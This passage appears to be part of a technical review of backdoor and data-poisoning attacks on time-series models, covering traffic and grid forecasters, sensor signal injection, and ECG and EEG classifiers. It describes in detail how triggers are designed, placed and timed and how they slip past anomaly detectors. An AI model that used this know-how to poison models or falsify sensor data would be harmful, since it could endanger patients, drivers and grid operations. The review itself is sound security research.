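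The attacker also needs access to the sensors. On PEMS03, the standard setting would mean writing synchronized false values for about 107 highway detectors for 20 minutes. Someone with that much access could also disrupt the forecasts without poisoning any training data. Liu and colleagues did this by altering the readings of 10% of the sensors in a traffic network, which raised the average forecast error from 1.98 to 6.13. The damage also spread, because these forecasters share information between neighbouring roads. In one of their demonstrations, changes of up to 50% in the speeds reported by a tenth of the sensors made forecasts for neighbouring roads up to 47% less accurate.

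A backdoor can still work with much smaller changes to the live readings than that kind of attack, and it lets the attacker choose the false forecast. Liu and colleagues' attacker can only make the forecasts wrong.

Whether a wrong forecast harms a road network depends on how controllers and drivers respond to it. A controller that also checks live counts would correct some errors, although the trigger falsifies those counts too while it lasts. Drivers who avoid a road because of a false warning change the traffic there, and the next forecast is based on the new counts. To measure the harm, researchers would have to connect a poisoned forecaster to a traffic simulator with working signals and drivers who respond. The PEMS data would not be enough, because they come from highways, where signals usually control only the entrances. *Mind the Intention* points out that BackTime uses simple hand-made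 target patterns and optimises only the forecast error, so its training does not favour the false forecast that would do the most damage.

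## Long horizons, delayed effects and attacks on the decision behind the forecast

BackTime steers forecasts of 12 steps. Its target pattern starts immediately after the trigger in every attacked channel, and the attacker designs the pattern's shape by hand. Three later attacks each relax one of these limits. BadTime steers forecasts of up to 720 steps, TDBA can start the target pattern later and at different times in different channels, and GridTroj searches for the false forecast that does the most harm to an electricity network's operation. In the BadTime and GridTroj experiments, the attacker also trains the forecaster, so better triggers are not the only reason for their stronger results.

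### BadTime: steering a long forecast

*BadTime* gives two reasons why long forecasts are hard for an attacker to control. The influence of a short trigger fades over hundreds of steps, and the false values are a tiny share of the training data. In the standard setting, the forecaster reads 96 steps and predicts the next 96, and the target pattern is a hump over the first 52 predicted steps of one channel. With seven channels, the hump covers 52 of the 672 values in a window's output. The attacker alters 10% of the windows, so less than 1% of the values the forecaster learns to predict are false. With 321 channels, the share is below 0.02%.

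In BadTime, the attacker runs the training service. The customer supplies the data, architecture and settings, much as in the case that Gu and colleagues considered. The attacker may change the data and the training procedure but not the architecture, because the customer can inspect it. Controlling the training lets the attacker alter windows one at a time, so false values appear only where the attacker wants them. BackTime instead alters the data table, which puts each false stretch in every window that overlaps it. BadTime's customer also never receives any poisoned data to examine.

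The attacker chooses which windows to alter by comparing the target channel's real future with the target pattern. In the standard setting, 30% of the altered windows are those whose future looks most like the pattern, and 70% are those whose future looks least like it. Suppose the pattern is a hump in electricity load. If the attacker altered only windows in which the load was about to rise anyway, the forecaster could link the hump to whatever usually comes before a rise, without learning to respond to the trigger, but in windows with a falling load, only the trigger can account for the hump.

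On ETTh1, a set of hourly electrical transformer readings, the triggered error was 0.372 with only similar windows, 0.333 with only dissimilar ones, 0.300 with an even mix and 0.408 with random windows. These errors are on standardised data, so they are much smaller than those for traffic counts. Results varied by 0.02 to 0.03 between runs, so the mix's advantage over dissimilar windows alone may be due to chance.

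The trigger occupies 14 steps in each of two channels. The attacker picks the channels with a graph attention network, which weighs how much each channel contributes to every other, and takes the two with the most weight on the target channel. The published procedure runs this network once, with no training step, so it is unclear what the weights measure. Choosing the channels at random instead raised the triggered error from 0.312 to 0.589, the largest increase from removing any part of the design. But two channels chosen at random from seven leave out the target channel five times in seven, while the network's choice typically includes it. The test may therefore mainly show that the trigger should include the target channel. A trigger in one channel did almost as well as one spread over two (0.363 against 0.336).

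The attacker also times each part of the trigger separately. If temperature affects electricity demand 20 hours later, a false temperature should come about 20 hours before the demand the attacker wants to change. For each chosen channel, the attacker tries lags of 14 to 50 steps and uses the one at which the channel has the highest correlation with later values of the target channel. Putting the trigger at the end of the input, as BackTime does, raised the triggered error to 0.445, and using random positions raised it to 0.435.

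To get the trigger's starting values, the attacker finds the moment in the training data when the target channel's real future looked most like the target pattern, and copies what the chosen channels did before it, each at its own lag. Lin and colleagues' Manhattan baseline does much the same but leaves the copied values fixed, whereas BadTime adjusts them every three epochs while the forecaster trains on them. With the copied values alone the triggered error was 0.502, and with fixed random values it was 0.525, so most of the reduction in error comes from the adjustment. The experiments don't include a trigger that starts from random values and is adjusted in the same way, so the benefit of starting from real data is uncertain.

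Finally, the attacker splits the training loss into three separately weighted averages, which cover the unaltered windows, the target channel in the altered windows, and the other channels in the altered windows, where forecasts should stay accurate. The false values therefore have a fixed weight in the loss, however rare they are. With an ordinary training loss, the triggered error rose to 0.561.

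### How far BadTime reaches

The main experiments use seven datasets (four of transformer readings, plus electricity use, weather and exchange rates) and six forecasters, all with a 96-step horizon. Averaged over the 42 combinations, the triggered error was 0.725 without an attack, 0.673 with BackTime and 0.288 with BadTime. BadTime raised clean error by 0.7% on average. The evidence for longer horizons comes from one dataset, ETTh1, and one forecaster, TimesNet.

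| Horizon (hours) | Clean error, no attack | Clean error, BadTime | Triggered error, no attack | Triggered error, BackTime | Triggered error, BadTime |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 96 | 0.424 | 0.435 | 0.781 | 0.750 | 0.336 |
| 192 | 0.464 | 0.459 | 0.848 | 0.768 | 0.465 |
| 336 | 0.470 | 0.474 | 0.904 | 0.781 | 0.467 |
| 720 | 0.493 | 0.508 | 0.960 | 0.857 | 0.505 |

At the 720-hour (30-day) horizon, the forecaster followed the false future about as closely as it normally follows the real one. But the target pattern fills only the first 55% of each forecast, and the triggered error also counts the remaining steps, where the forecaster is supposed to predict the real future. At the 96-hour horizon, a forecaster that reproduced the pattern perfectly would still have a triggered error of about 0.19 if its error on the other 44 steps were the usual 0.42. As in Lin and colleagues' tests, the "no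 attack" figures come from untouched inputs, so they don't measure how the false readings alone would affect a clean forecaster.

Steering more channels is harder, and the triggered error rose to 0.512 when five of the seven channels were under attack. The attack may also be sensitive to the trigger's timing. The trigger is fixed, so the attacker can prepare it in advance, but in training it always sits at the same distance from the start of the forecast. If the forecast were made an hour later, the trigger would be one step out of place, and the experiments don't cover that case.

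BadTime limits trigger size less strictly than BackTime, allowing any value between the channel's historical minimum and maximum. Two anomaly detectors still had average AUCs of only 0.44 to 0.63 on triggered inputs, where 0.5 is guessing. BadTime also reports a control in which the readings at the same positions were shifted by three standard deviations, and the detectors then reached 0.63 to 1.00. They could therefore usually detect large changes at those positions, although one of them barely detected the shift in the weather data.

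A suspicious customer can also retrain the finished model on clean data. On three datasets, retraining with 10% of the training data reduced the backdoor's effect by 29% to 65%. Retraining with 50% reduced it by 86% to 95%, but it also repeats much of the work the customer paid for.

Nguyen and colleagues object that BadTime's attacker needs full control of training and of all the input channels, which in practice often come from separate sources. They are right about training, but their point about channels doesn't fit the current version of BadTime, in which the trigger occupies two channels even when the dataset has 321. They did not test their own defence against BadTime.

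### TDBA: delaying the false future

*Beyond Immediate Activation* presents a "temporally decoupled backdoor attack" (TDBA), in which the target pattern no longer has to follow the trigger immediately. In the road example from the previous section, the trigger ends at 17:15 and BackTime's false jam begins at 17:20 on every attacked road. Real congestion spreads, because queues back up from one junction to the next and drivers who leave a blocked road fill others. With TDBA, the attacker could make the jam start at 17:20 on one road, 17:30 on the next and 17:40 on a third.

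For this to work, the trigger has to tell the forecaster when the pattern should start. The attacker chooses a delay for each channel and turns it into a row of weights, one for each possible starting position, using a bell curve centred on the chosen one. A forecast of 12 steps has room for a seven-step pattern at six positions. For a delay of two steps, their weights are about 0.05, 0.24, 0.40, 0.24, 0.05 and 0.00. The trigger generator then has an extra term:

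ĝ = A · Xᵀ · W + A · Pᵀ · W_P

The first term is the simplified BackTime generator. In the second, P holds the position weights and W_P is a learned 12 × 4 matrix that converts them into changes to the four trigger values. The same road with the same recent traffic therefore gets a different trigger for each delay. Because the curve is smooth, neighbouring delays produce similar weights, which should make them easier to learn than six unrelated codes. The matrix A mixes the position weights across similar roads, so a road's trigger depends partly on the delays chosen for those roads.

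The attacker trains the generator against a surrogate forecaster, as BackTime does, and does not take part in the victim's training. The loss measures errors inside the target pattern separately from errors elsewhere, and it gives less weight to patterns that start later. A second version of TDBA replaces the graph generator with a model that forecasts backwards, from the false future to the trigger.

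*Beyond Immediate Activation* reports tests on three traffic datasets, weather data and ETTh1, using the same three forecasters and poisoning rates as BackTime. The triggered errors are averages, counted only at the time steps and channels where the pattern should appear.

| Dataset | BackTime | Manhattan | TDBA, graph generator | TDBA, backward forecaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEMS03 | 22.04 | 18.61 | 17.21 | 19.72 |
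| PEMS04 | 30.75 | 38.54 | 27.85 | 27.40 |
| PEMS08 | 25.10 | 32.58 | 17.52 | 17.79 |
| Weather | 23.22 | 7.39 | 3.68 | 3.48 |
| ETTh1 | 2.74 | 3.51 | 2.90 | 2.22 |

On PEMS03, the clean error was 18.3 with the graph generator and 17.5 with BackTime. The results table doesn't include a forecaster trained on clean data, so it is unknown how much either attack worsens ordinary forecasts. The clean errors given for PEMS03 and PEMS08 are both 18.32, which is probably a copying mistake.

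BackTime was at a disadvantage in this test. The researchers trained a separate BackTime generator for each delay, using the same delay in every channel, then tested them all on inputs with a random delay in each channel. A generator trained for one delay would match a given channel only about one time in six. The results show that BackTime can't time its patterns channel by channel, a task it wasn't designed for. They are weak evidence of which attack is stronger when the pattern follows the trigger immediately.

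Manhattan can't signal a delay either, yet its error was within 1.4 cars of TDBA's on PEMS03. With an upward trend as the target pattern, one forecaster's errors were 17.73 for Manhattan and 17.70 for TDBA. A low error is therefore weak evidence that the forecaster learned the timing. This may be because a small pattern near the last reading is close to a flat forecast wherever the pattern starts.

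Removing the position weights is a more direct test, and it raised the graph version's triggered error from 16.9 to 30.6. Random triggers did better, with an error of 25.8 on the same forecaster and data. The reduced version therefore seems to have failed in some other way too, and the increase in error probably overstates what the position weights contribute.

The tested delays are also much shorter than those in the paper's motivating example, in which an attacker acts around 18:00 to falsify forecasts for a highway an hour later and for roads near metro stations two and a half hours later. The longest delay in the experiments is five steps, or 25 minutes of traffic data.

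### GridTroj: choosing the forecast error that costs most

BackTime, BadTime and TDBA are all designed to bring the forecast close to a shape the attacker chose. *Mind the Intention* points out that a forecast matters because of the decision it leads to, and that errors of the same size can have very different consequences.

Suppose an electricity network needs 10 MWh one evening and its solar panels will supply 4 MWh. With an accurate forecast, the operator stores 6 MWh in batteries at midday, when power costs €50 per MWh. If the solar forecast is 3 MWh too high, the operator stores only 3 MWh and has to buy the missing 3 MWh at the evening price of €200 per MWh, which costs an extra €450. If the forecast is 3 MWh too low, the operator stores 3 MWh too many, which costs at most €150, and the energy is still in the battery the next day.

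GridTroj's attacker solves the operator's optimisation problem for many candidate forecasts. They first find the part of the day in which a forecast error raises the cost most. Then they search the historical data for stretches that would be costly if the operator wrongly expected them, and adjust these within physical limits. They choose the channels to alter by the same measure. They place the trigger in the parts of the recent past that a clean forecaster relies on most for the chosen period, often the same hours on several previous days. Like TDBA, GridTroj gives its generator the position of the target pattern, and like BadTime it alters both similar and dissimilar windows, though it judges similarity by operating cost. A small extra network estimates how much less harm the attack does when the forecast misses the target, so that training favours the more damaging misses.

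The researchers simulated three operating tasks on four standard test networks with 13 to 123 connection points. Voltage control sets transformers and capacitors to keep voltages within limits and reduce losses. Economic dispatch schedules batteries and purchases from the main grid at the lowest cost. The third task combines both and adds electric-car charging. In each of 200 scenarios per task and network, a solver made a schedule z from the forecast ŷ, and the researchers applied it to the real values y:

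gap = [J(z(ŷ), y) − J(z(y), y)] / J(z(y), y)

J is the quantity the operator minimises. The gap is how much worse the schedule turned out than one made with perfect knowledge. The table gives the average gap, followed by the share of voltages outside the permitted range.

| Task | No attack | BackTime | BadTime | GridTroj |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voltage control | 11.0%, 0.12% | 46.2%, 0.43% | 59.9%, 0.58% | 87.3%, 0.80% |
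| Economic dispatch | 1.3%, 0.07% | 13.3%, 0.15% | 15.0%, 0.18% | 18.5%, 0.28% |
| Combined | 3.1%, 0.14% | 17.2%, 0.30% | 19.9%, 0.40% | 27.8%, 0.48% |

GridTroj did the most harm in every task. In voltage control, J includes a penalty for voltages outside the limits, so the gap is not a sum of money. BackTime's simple target raised the dispatch gap about tenfold, which is 70% of the increase GridTroj achieved. This result comes from *Mind the Intention* and suggests a weakness in the paper's argument that BackTime and BadTime often fail to cause meaningful disruption.

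GridTroj raised the mean absolute error on clean inputs from 0.163 to 0.172 for the 33-point network and by 4% to 16% for the others. The paper doesn't report the mean absolute error on triggered inputs for its main tests. In a side test of how many channels to alter, the mean squared difference between the forecast and the target pattern was 0.043.

In one detailed example, the false forecast overestimated solar output. The transformer and capacitor settings did not change, but the batteries stored too little, the network bought power at peak prices, and the operator had to cut or interrupt car charging in the evening. When the researchers assumed that the operator could not reduce charging in real time, the solver found no workable schedule. They call this a severe security failure, but did not simulate an outage. In these simulations, the car-charging plan and all on-off and stepwise settings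 are based on the advance forecast, so an operator who revised them during the day would probably lose less.

The paper describes the attacker as having no access to the forecaster's architecture or training, but in its published algorithm the attacker trains the forecaster together with the trigger generator. No experiment has a victim train a fresh model on the poisoned data. The attacker must also be able to evaluate the operator's optimisation problem. A vendor that supplies forecasts might have this access, but it could send false forecasts without a backdoor. A backdoor is more useful to a vendor that hands over a model for the operator to run.

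### Comparing the forecasting attacks

The errors for BackTime and TDBA are averages on PEMS03, and BadTime's are for TimesNet on ETTh1 at 96 steps. GridTroj's clean errors are for the 33-point network, and its triggered error is the squared error from the side test. Where two figures appear, the first is without the attack and the second is with it.

| Attack | Longest horizon tested | Start of the target pattern | Who trains the forecaster | Clean error | Triggered error |
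|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BackTime | 12 steps (1 hour) | first step of the forecast | victim | 17.3, 18.2 | 35.6, 17.5 |
| TDBA | 12 steps (1 hour) | up to 5 steps later, set for each channel | victim | 18.3 | 17.2 |
| BadTime | 720 steps (30 days) | first step of the forecast | attacker | 0.424, 0.435 | 0.781, 0.336 |
| GridTroj | 96 steps (1 day) | the most costly part of the day | attacker | 0.163, 0.172 | 0.043 (squared) |

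The errors can't be compared across papers, because the units differ and BadTime includes the steps after the pattern in its error, while TDBA excludes them. TDBA and BackTime assume the same attacker access, so they could be compared fairly, but only in a test where the pattern immediately follows the trigger.

BadTime's comparison with BackTime is less fair. BadTime fits its trigger to the same forecaster it attacks, and its designers tuned two loss weights for each combination of dataset and forecaster. Lin and colleagues designed BackTime for attackers without that access. With an ordinary training loss, BadTime loses more than half of its lead over BackTime on ETTh1, even though its attacker still controls the training. Like TSBA, BadTime might do worse if the victim did the training, but nobody has tested this. In independent experiments in *Mind the Intention*, BadTime's operating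 gaps were 13% to 30% larger than BackTime's, so BadTime does seem stronger, though by less than the triggered errors in its own paper suggest.

GridTroj's comparison with the other two backdoors mainly measures how much knowing the operator's costs helps the attack. Removing the planning stage and keeping the rest of GridTroj eliminated 85% to 95% of its lead over BackTime. GridTroj also did more harm than two older cost-based attacks that don't use backdoors. But those attacks ran on a linear regression and an older recurrent network, while GridTroj ran on a modern attention model, so differences between the forecasters may explain part of that result.

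## Getting the trigger through the sensor

Most experiments so far have added the trigger to numbers stored in a file. In a working system those numbers come from a sensor, and a trigger that starts in the physical world has to survive every step before it reaches the model. The few tests of this suggest that such triggers can get through, but work less often than triggers added in software.

### The signal path

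A fitness tracker measures the movement of the wrist. A transducer turns the movement into a voltage, an amplifier strengthens the voltage, and an analogue filter removes fluctuations too fast to be movement. A digitiser measures the voltage at regular intervals and rounds each measurement to a number. The tracker sends the numbers to a phone or server, where software prepares them for the model.

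| Stage | How a false signal could get in | What could distort it |
|---|---|---|
| Physical quantity | the attacker changes what the sensor measures | the real process, which mixes with the trigger |
| Transducer | sound, light or another stimulus that the part responds to by accident | uneven response, which differs between sensor models |
| Amplifier and filter | interference picked up by the wiring | clipping of large signals, removal of some frequencies |
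| Digitiser | fast interference that sampling turns into a slow signal | rounding, drift in the sampling rate |
| Network | false readings in place of real ones | lost or late readings |
| Preprocessing | altered software | resampling, filtering, normalisation, the cutting of windows |
| Model | a backdoor or altered weights | retraining |

A filter rounds off sudden jumps, so a square block would reach the model in a different shape. Filtering can also remove a trigger completely. Jiang and colleagues' hum imitates mains interference, which ECG software commonly filters out, so a real hum at the mains frequency might never reach the classifier. Resampling changes a trigger's length, so halving the sampling rate shrinks a block of 15 time steps to seven or eight.

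Normalisation can change the trigger's height. Suppose a heartbeat model rescales each window so that its lowest value is 0 and its highest is 1. The attacker trains the backdoor with a bump of 0.2 millivolts on heartbeats that span 1 millivolt, so the model learns a bump of height 0.2. If a patient's heartbeats span 2 millivolts, the same bump is only 0.1 high after rescaling. Rescaling also completely removes a trigger that raises the whole window by a constant amount.

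The attacker also rarely knows when a window starts. If the software cuts a recording into separate windows of 100 samples, a 15-sample trigger fits inside one window from only 86 of the 100 possible starting positions. Even then, it may land at a position that didn't occur in training. *Backdoor Attack in the Physical World* (Li, Zhai and colleagues, 2021) found that fixed image triggers become much less effective when their position or appearance differs from training. Simple pulses avoid part of this problem in brain recordings, because they don't have to line up with the start of a window.

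*Backdooring Acoustic Foundation Models for Physically Realizable Triggers* (2026) presents an attack on audio models in which the attacker can only play a sound near the microphone, without knowing what else it will record or where in the recording the sound will fall. TSBA and FreqBack don't meet these conditions because both compute each trigger from the finished window.

An attacker can also add the trigger after the sensor has recorded the signal. *Threat Vectors and the State of the Art in Defense Methods* describes a backdoor for brain-computer interfaces whose trigger is a filter applied during signal processing, which leaves the raw recording unchanged.

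### False data and signal injection

An attacker who sends false data changes readings after the digitiser has produced them, on the device, on the network or on a server, so the trigger reaches the preprocessing software exactly as designed. Chathoth and Lee (2025), in *Dynamic Black-box Backdoor Attacks on IoT Sensory Data*, assume this kind of access to a smartwatch's motion readings before they reach a cloud service, and simulated attacks on water plants usually assume similar access. Cryptographic signatures can protect readings on the network unless the attacker controls the device that signs them.

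In a signal injection attack, the attacker uses physical or electronic interference to make the sensor or its wiring produce a false waveform, which the device then digitises and signs as usual. Giechaskiel and Rasmussen (2019), in *Taxonomy and Challenges of Out-of-Band Signal Injection Attacks and Defenses*, point out that no one can authenticate the conversion from a physical quantity to an analogue signal.

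In *SoK*, a review of sensor attacks, Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) sort the underlying weaknesses into two types. In the first, the false signal is the kind the sensor measures but is too strong or too fast for it, such as ultrasound reaching a microphone. In the second, the false signal is a different kind, such as laser light that makes a microphone register sound.

Sound can mislead a motion sensor in this second way, as Trippel, Weisse and colleagues (2017), in *WALNUT*, showed. The accelerometers they studied contain a tiny mass on springs and work out acceleration from how far the mass moves. Sound waves also push the mass, and the right tone makes it resonate. The measured signal is then the sum of the real acceleration s(t) and a false one a(t), weakened by a factor A on its way to the sensor:

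ŝ(t) = s(t) + A · a(t)

The false part of the signal vibrates much faster than ordinary movement, so a good filter removes it. Trippel and colleagues found two ways that real sensors fail to do this. If the filter is too weak, some of the vibration reaches the digitiser, which samples too rarely to follow it and records a slower wave instead, much as a fast wheel can seem to turn slowly on film. The other failure occurs when the amplifier cuts off the signal's peaks more on one side than the other. This shifts the signal's average, and the filter passes the shift as if it were a steady acceleration.

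Trippel and colleagues tested 20 accelerometer models from five manufacturers. They could cause false fluctuating readings in 75% of them and false constant readings in 65%. They also made a fitness tracker count 3,000 false steps an hour and steered a toy car by playing a music file on the phone that controlled it. Sampling at random moments reduces the fluctuating readings, because a regular vibration no longer produces a regular false reading, but it doesn't repair the amplifier.

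These demonstrations produced a steady rhythm or a constant shift, both much easier to inject than a detailed waveform. Tu, Lin and colleagues say in *Injected and Delivered* that few earlier acoustic attacks effectively controlled the sensors in real systems, partly because they ignored drift in the digitiser's sampling rate. The same drift could slowly change the shape of an injected trigger.

Electromagnetic interference enters through the wiring, which acts as an unintended antenna. In *Ghost Talk*, Foo Kune, Backes and colleagues (2013) focused on analogue sensors because their signals are often only a few millivolts, so a weak false voltage can dominate the real one. They connected an ECG monitor to a simulator of a patient in ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart quivers without pumping. The monitor's filters removed their fast signals, so they sent a slow one that resembled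 a heartbeat, and the monitor displayed a regular pulse of 66 beats per minute.

That setup favoured the attacker, because two of the monitor's leads were disconnected and lay within five centimetres of the antenna. The researchers also misled implantable heart devices from one to two metres away in open air, but the range fell below five centimetres in salt water, which they used to imitate the body. They proposed shielding, better filters, and a check for apparent heartbeats that follow a pacing pulse too soon for real heart tissue to have contracted again.

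Both studies show that false waveforms can enter a sensor, which is necessary but not sufficient for an injected trigger, and neither study tried to fool a machine-learning model.

### Adversarial heartbeats through ECG hardware

Ono, Sugawara and colleagues (2021) came closest to testing a physical trigger on a heartbeat classifier, in *Application of Adversarial Examples to Physical ECG Signals*. They attacked a model without a backdoor, so their waveforms are adversarial examples, but these had to meet much the same conditions as a physical trigger. A single waveform had to work on any heartbeat, at any position within the beat, and stay within the frequencies that the ECG filter passes. It also had to be small enough that the software that splits a recording into beats would not count it as an extra beat.

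Ono and colleagues looked for the waveform a that maximises

E[log P(y_t | b + T(a, x))] − λ Σ_f |M(f) · F_f(a)|

The first term is the log-probability that the classifier gives to the target class y_t, averaged over many heartbeats b and random shifts x, where T moves the waveform by x. In the second term, F_f(a) is the waveform's strength at frequency f, and M(f) is 1 for frequencies that the filter removes and 0 for the others. This term penalises any part of the waveform that the filter would remove, and λ sets how heavily. The researchers then lowered the limit on the waveform's height step by step for as long as the waveform still worked often enough.

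In software, the first of two waveforms turned beats into premature beats from the upper part of the heart 65.4% of the time, and the second turned them into premature ventricular beats 56.2% of the time. The waveforms' heights were 19% and 40% of the normalised heartbeat, well above the 10% cap that Jiang and colleagues put on TSBA.

For the hardware test, the researchers recorded a healthy volunteer's ECG and added the waveforms to the signal by wire, just before the final digitiser. The attacking device monitored the signal for five seconds, then adjusted the waveform to the volunteer's heart rate and amplitude. The researchers ran ten two-minute trials with each waveform, injecting it 40 times per trial, and ten with no injections.

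The first waveform produced about five more premature beats per trial than the control and the second about three, for success rates of roughly 12% and 8%. These figures are uncertain because the classifier misread about 7.8% of the volunteer's normal beats without any attack. The second waveform also sent about 45 beats per trial into wrong classes other than its target, far more than it sent into the target class.

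Ono and colleagues attribute part of the loss to hardware noise and to crude scaling, which used one average beat length for each five-second stretch and so didn't fit every beat. A waveform that landed on a heartbeat's peak also changed the height of the whole beat, which affects normalisation. These problems would distort a backdoor trigger too. A backdoored classifier might be less affected, because its attacker can include shifted and distorted triggers in the training data, but we can't tell by how much from this experiment. The researchers also admit that a specialist looking at the ECG would notice the added noise.

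### Backdoor triggers through real sensors

Few studies have tested backdoors with physical triggers. Recent work with physically motivated triggers, such as the sensor-value trigger in *Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics* (2026), often relies on benchmark data. Two projects from 2025 and 2026 did use real sensors, and both put the trigger into the physical quantity being measured rather than injecting a false signal. Some attacks on wearables do the same by using the wearer's own movements.

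In structural health monitoring, sensors send vibrations through a structure and a model estimates the position and size of any defect. In *SHM* (2026), the French research institute CEA-List put a backdoor in a model that inspects a metal plate. The trigger was an object placed on the plate, meant to make the model estimate a size so small that nobody would repair the defect. The attack worked in over 80% of cases with the physical object and in over 90% when the researchers added the trigger digitally. CEA-List calls this the first experiment of its kind.

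Earlier results were weaker. *Deceiving Defect Detection*, a September 2025 workshop presentation of the same work, reported a 51.8% success rate for the physical attack, against 85.7% to 98.2% for digital triggers. The object changes how waves travel through the plate, so it alters the measurement of the defect it is meant to hide. The attack worked when the object and the defect were both far enough from the ring of sensors, and failed when one masked the other. Better placement may explain part of the later improvement.

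The backdoor also raised the average error in estimated defect size on normal data from 1.51 to 2.06 millimetres, while the error in position stayed the same. The attack counted as successful when the estimated size fell below 1 millimetre, which is less than the clean model's average error. A clean model might therefore sometimes produce such an estimate, particularly with an object disturbing the waves. Neither account reports how often the object caused this in a clean model, so it is unclear how much of the attack's success was due to the backdoor.

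*BADControl* (Burbano, Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) attacks cruise control that keeps a car at a safe distance from the one in front. The controllers are simple formulas, not neural networks, with a few numbers that engineers tune on driving data. By altering that data, the attacker makes the controller overreact to one particular rhythm of speeding up and slowing down, while it remains stable and otherwise drives normally. The trigger is another car driving in that rhythm, which the victim's sensors measure correctly.

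In tests with two small robot vehicles, the manoeuvre caused a collision in 50% of attempts when the leading vehicle changed its speed slightly, and in 100% when it changed its speed more. Without the backdoor, the same manoeuvres never caused a collision. There were few runs per setting, and the researchers installed the backdoored controller themselves, but the difference is too large to be due to chance. In simulation, moderate random errors in the attacker's driving didn't reduce the number of crashes, and with larger errors about 60% of them still happened.

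A rhythm is a robust trigger because it has no exact starting point and keeps most of its strength at the same frequency when distorted. This suggests that a hum might work as a trigger for a classifier, but the result may not carry over, because a network that recognises a rhythm differs from a controller that amplifies one.

### Does the attacker need a backdoor?

An attacker who can falsify a sensor's readings may not need a backdoor. If they can write any readings they like, they can replace a patient's abnormal heartbeats with a recording of normal ones, and a classifier without a backdoor will label them normal. They don't need to poison any training data or know anything about the model.

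*Anywhere, Any-Stymie* (2026) hides malware in a LiDAR, a laser scanner that many self-driving cars use to measure distances. An outside light signal activates the malware, which then falsifies the scanner's output. The attack is "model-agnostic" because it corrupts the data before it reaches any model. *SenTrojan* (2026) builds hidden triggers into sensor hardware and reports that they worked reliably across 14 sensors.

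Chathoth and Lee's attack also works without a backdoor, despite the paper's title. Instead of retraining the classifier, they train a generator that adds a small change to each window of motion readings. The classifier assigned the altered windows to the target class 91% to 98% of the time on three datasets. An attacker who can run such a generator on the victim's device gains little by also poisoning the model.

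One reply is that a backdoor needs a smaller or simpler change. Chathoth and Lee's generator has to read each window before altering it, which someone injecting a signal live cannot do. When they shifted every reading by one unit, up or down according to its sign, the success rates were only 39% to 72%, although the changes were more than four times as large on average. Ono and colleagues used a single waveform for all beats, which also had to be tall. Jiang and colleagues' fainter hum worked on about three quarters of inputs to poisoned classifiers. This comparison is rough because the datasets differ, but it suggests that a backdoor is most useful to an attacker who can add only one crude, fixed pattern.

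A backdoor can also reduce the number of channels the attacker has to alter. *Physics-Constrained Backdoor Attacks on Power System Fault Localization* (2022) attacked a model that locates faults in an electricity network. With 2% to 10% of the training data poisoned, altering a single input value made the model place most faults at one chosen location out of 86. But the altered value was large, and a comparison with neighbouring measurements might catch it. This reduction is smaller for an attack like BackTime, which needs false readings from many road sensors at once.

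The third reply is that a backdoor lets the attacker choose the outcome. This matters when the attacker's access is too crude to fake a convincing signal, as with Ono and colleagues' second waveform, which mostly produced the wrong kind of error. It matters much less when the attacker can replace the whole signal, because they can then choose the outcome without a backdoor, for example by substituting a recording of normal heartbeats.

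A backdoor attacker may also need to know less about the model. Ono and colleagues conclude that their attack would need hospital staff with access to the device and inside knowledge of the classifier. Someone who had poisoned a public ECG dataset would need to know only their own trigger, but they would still have to get it into the patient's signal, and the hospital's supplier would have to have trained on that dataset.

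A backdoor is therefore most useful when the attacker has good access to the training data but poor access to the sensor later. The attacks using the object on the metal plate and the car driving in a rhythm fit this description, because neither attacker touches the victim's sensors during the attack. Many of the digital experiments instead assume an insider who can rewrite a hospital's or a traffic authority's live data.

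## Brain-computer interfaces and electrocardiogram models

Brain and heart recordings begin as very weak voltages at electrodes on the skin, where interference gets in easily. One research group has designed a trigger for brain recordings that an attacker might be able to add from outside the device. Most other triggers for these signals need access to the software that handles the recording.

### What the models decide

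An electroencephalogram (EEG) records voltages on the scalp, usually from a few dozen electrodes, each picking up the combined activity of huge numbers of brain cells. A brain-computer interface (BCI) uses a classifier to turn these recordings into commands or judgements. Some BCIs identify which movement a person is imagining. Others flash letters or pictures and detect the brain's response to the one the person wants. The signal is noisy and differs between people, so a classifier makes many errors on people who were not in its training data.

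An ECG has fewer channels than an EEG, sometimes only one, and a much clearer repeating shape. A model may label each heartbeat, as Wang and colleagues' model does, or give one diagnosis for a whole recording.

### Pulses as a trigger

Meng and colleagues used a train of short rectangular pulses, which resembles common electrical interference:

k(t) = a if nT + φ ≤ t < nT + φ + dT for some whole number n, and 0 otherwise

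Here a is the height of the pulses, T is the time from the start of one pulse to the start of the next, d is the fraction of T that each pulse lasts, and φ shifts the whole pulse train. In the main experiments T was 0.2 seconds and d was 10%, so a one-second window contains about five pulses.

Earlier attacks on BCIs used adversarial examples, which are hard to apply to a live recording. The attacker had to know the whole window and its starting time in advance, and each electrode needed its own disturbance. A pulse train avoids the timing problem because it repeats, so shifting it by a full period changes almost nothing. The attacker's uncertainty about the starting time shrinks to an offset of less than 0.2 seconds. Meng and colleagues gave each poisoned recording a random offset from most of that range, so the classifier learned to respond to the pulses wherever they fell. *Adversarial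 Attacks and Defenses in Physiological Computing* (2021), a review, called the pulse attack the most practical BCI attack so far.

The pulses also remain after ordinary filtering, though their shape changes. A train with this period is a sum of waves at 5, 10, 15 hertz and so on. Meng and colleagues' software kept only frequencies from 1 to 40 hertz, or from 8 to 30 hertz in one task, and both bands include several of these waves.

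The tests used three public datasets. To simulate an outside attacker, Meng and colleagues trained the classifier on poisoned recordings from a single person and clean recordings from other people, then tested it on someone new. The table gives the results for EEGNet, a small convolutional network designed for EEG, with the largest pulses.

| What the classifier decides | Clean training recordings | Poisoned recordings | Clean accuracy after poisoning | Success rate before poisoning | Success rate after poisoning |
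|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the person saw the speller make an error | about 2,200 | about 220 | 65.3% | 8.9% | 90.8% |
| Whether the person imagined moving the right hand or both feet | 1,664 | 160 | 62.1% | 5.0% | 86.6% |
| Whether a flashed picture was the one the person wanted | about 5,800 | about 580 | 66.5% | 0.7% | 98.4% |

Poisoning changed clean accuracy by no more than a point in all three tasks, but accuracy was already low. The attack succeeded 98.7% of the time on the error task and 81.4% on imagined movement against DeepCNN, a larger network. Older methods that combine the electrodes and then apply logistic regression were about as vulnerable on the error and picture tasks. On imagined movement, the attack reached only 37.5% against one of them, which Meng and colleagues take as a sign of resilience. But that classifier was only 54.4% accurate on this two-class task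 before poisoning, so there was little for an attack to exploit.

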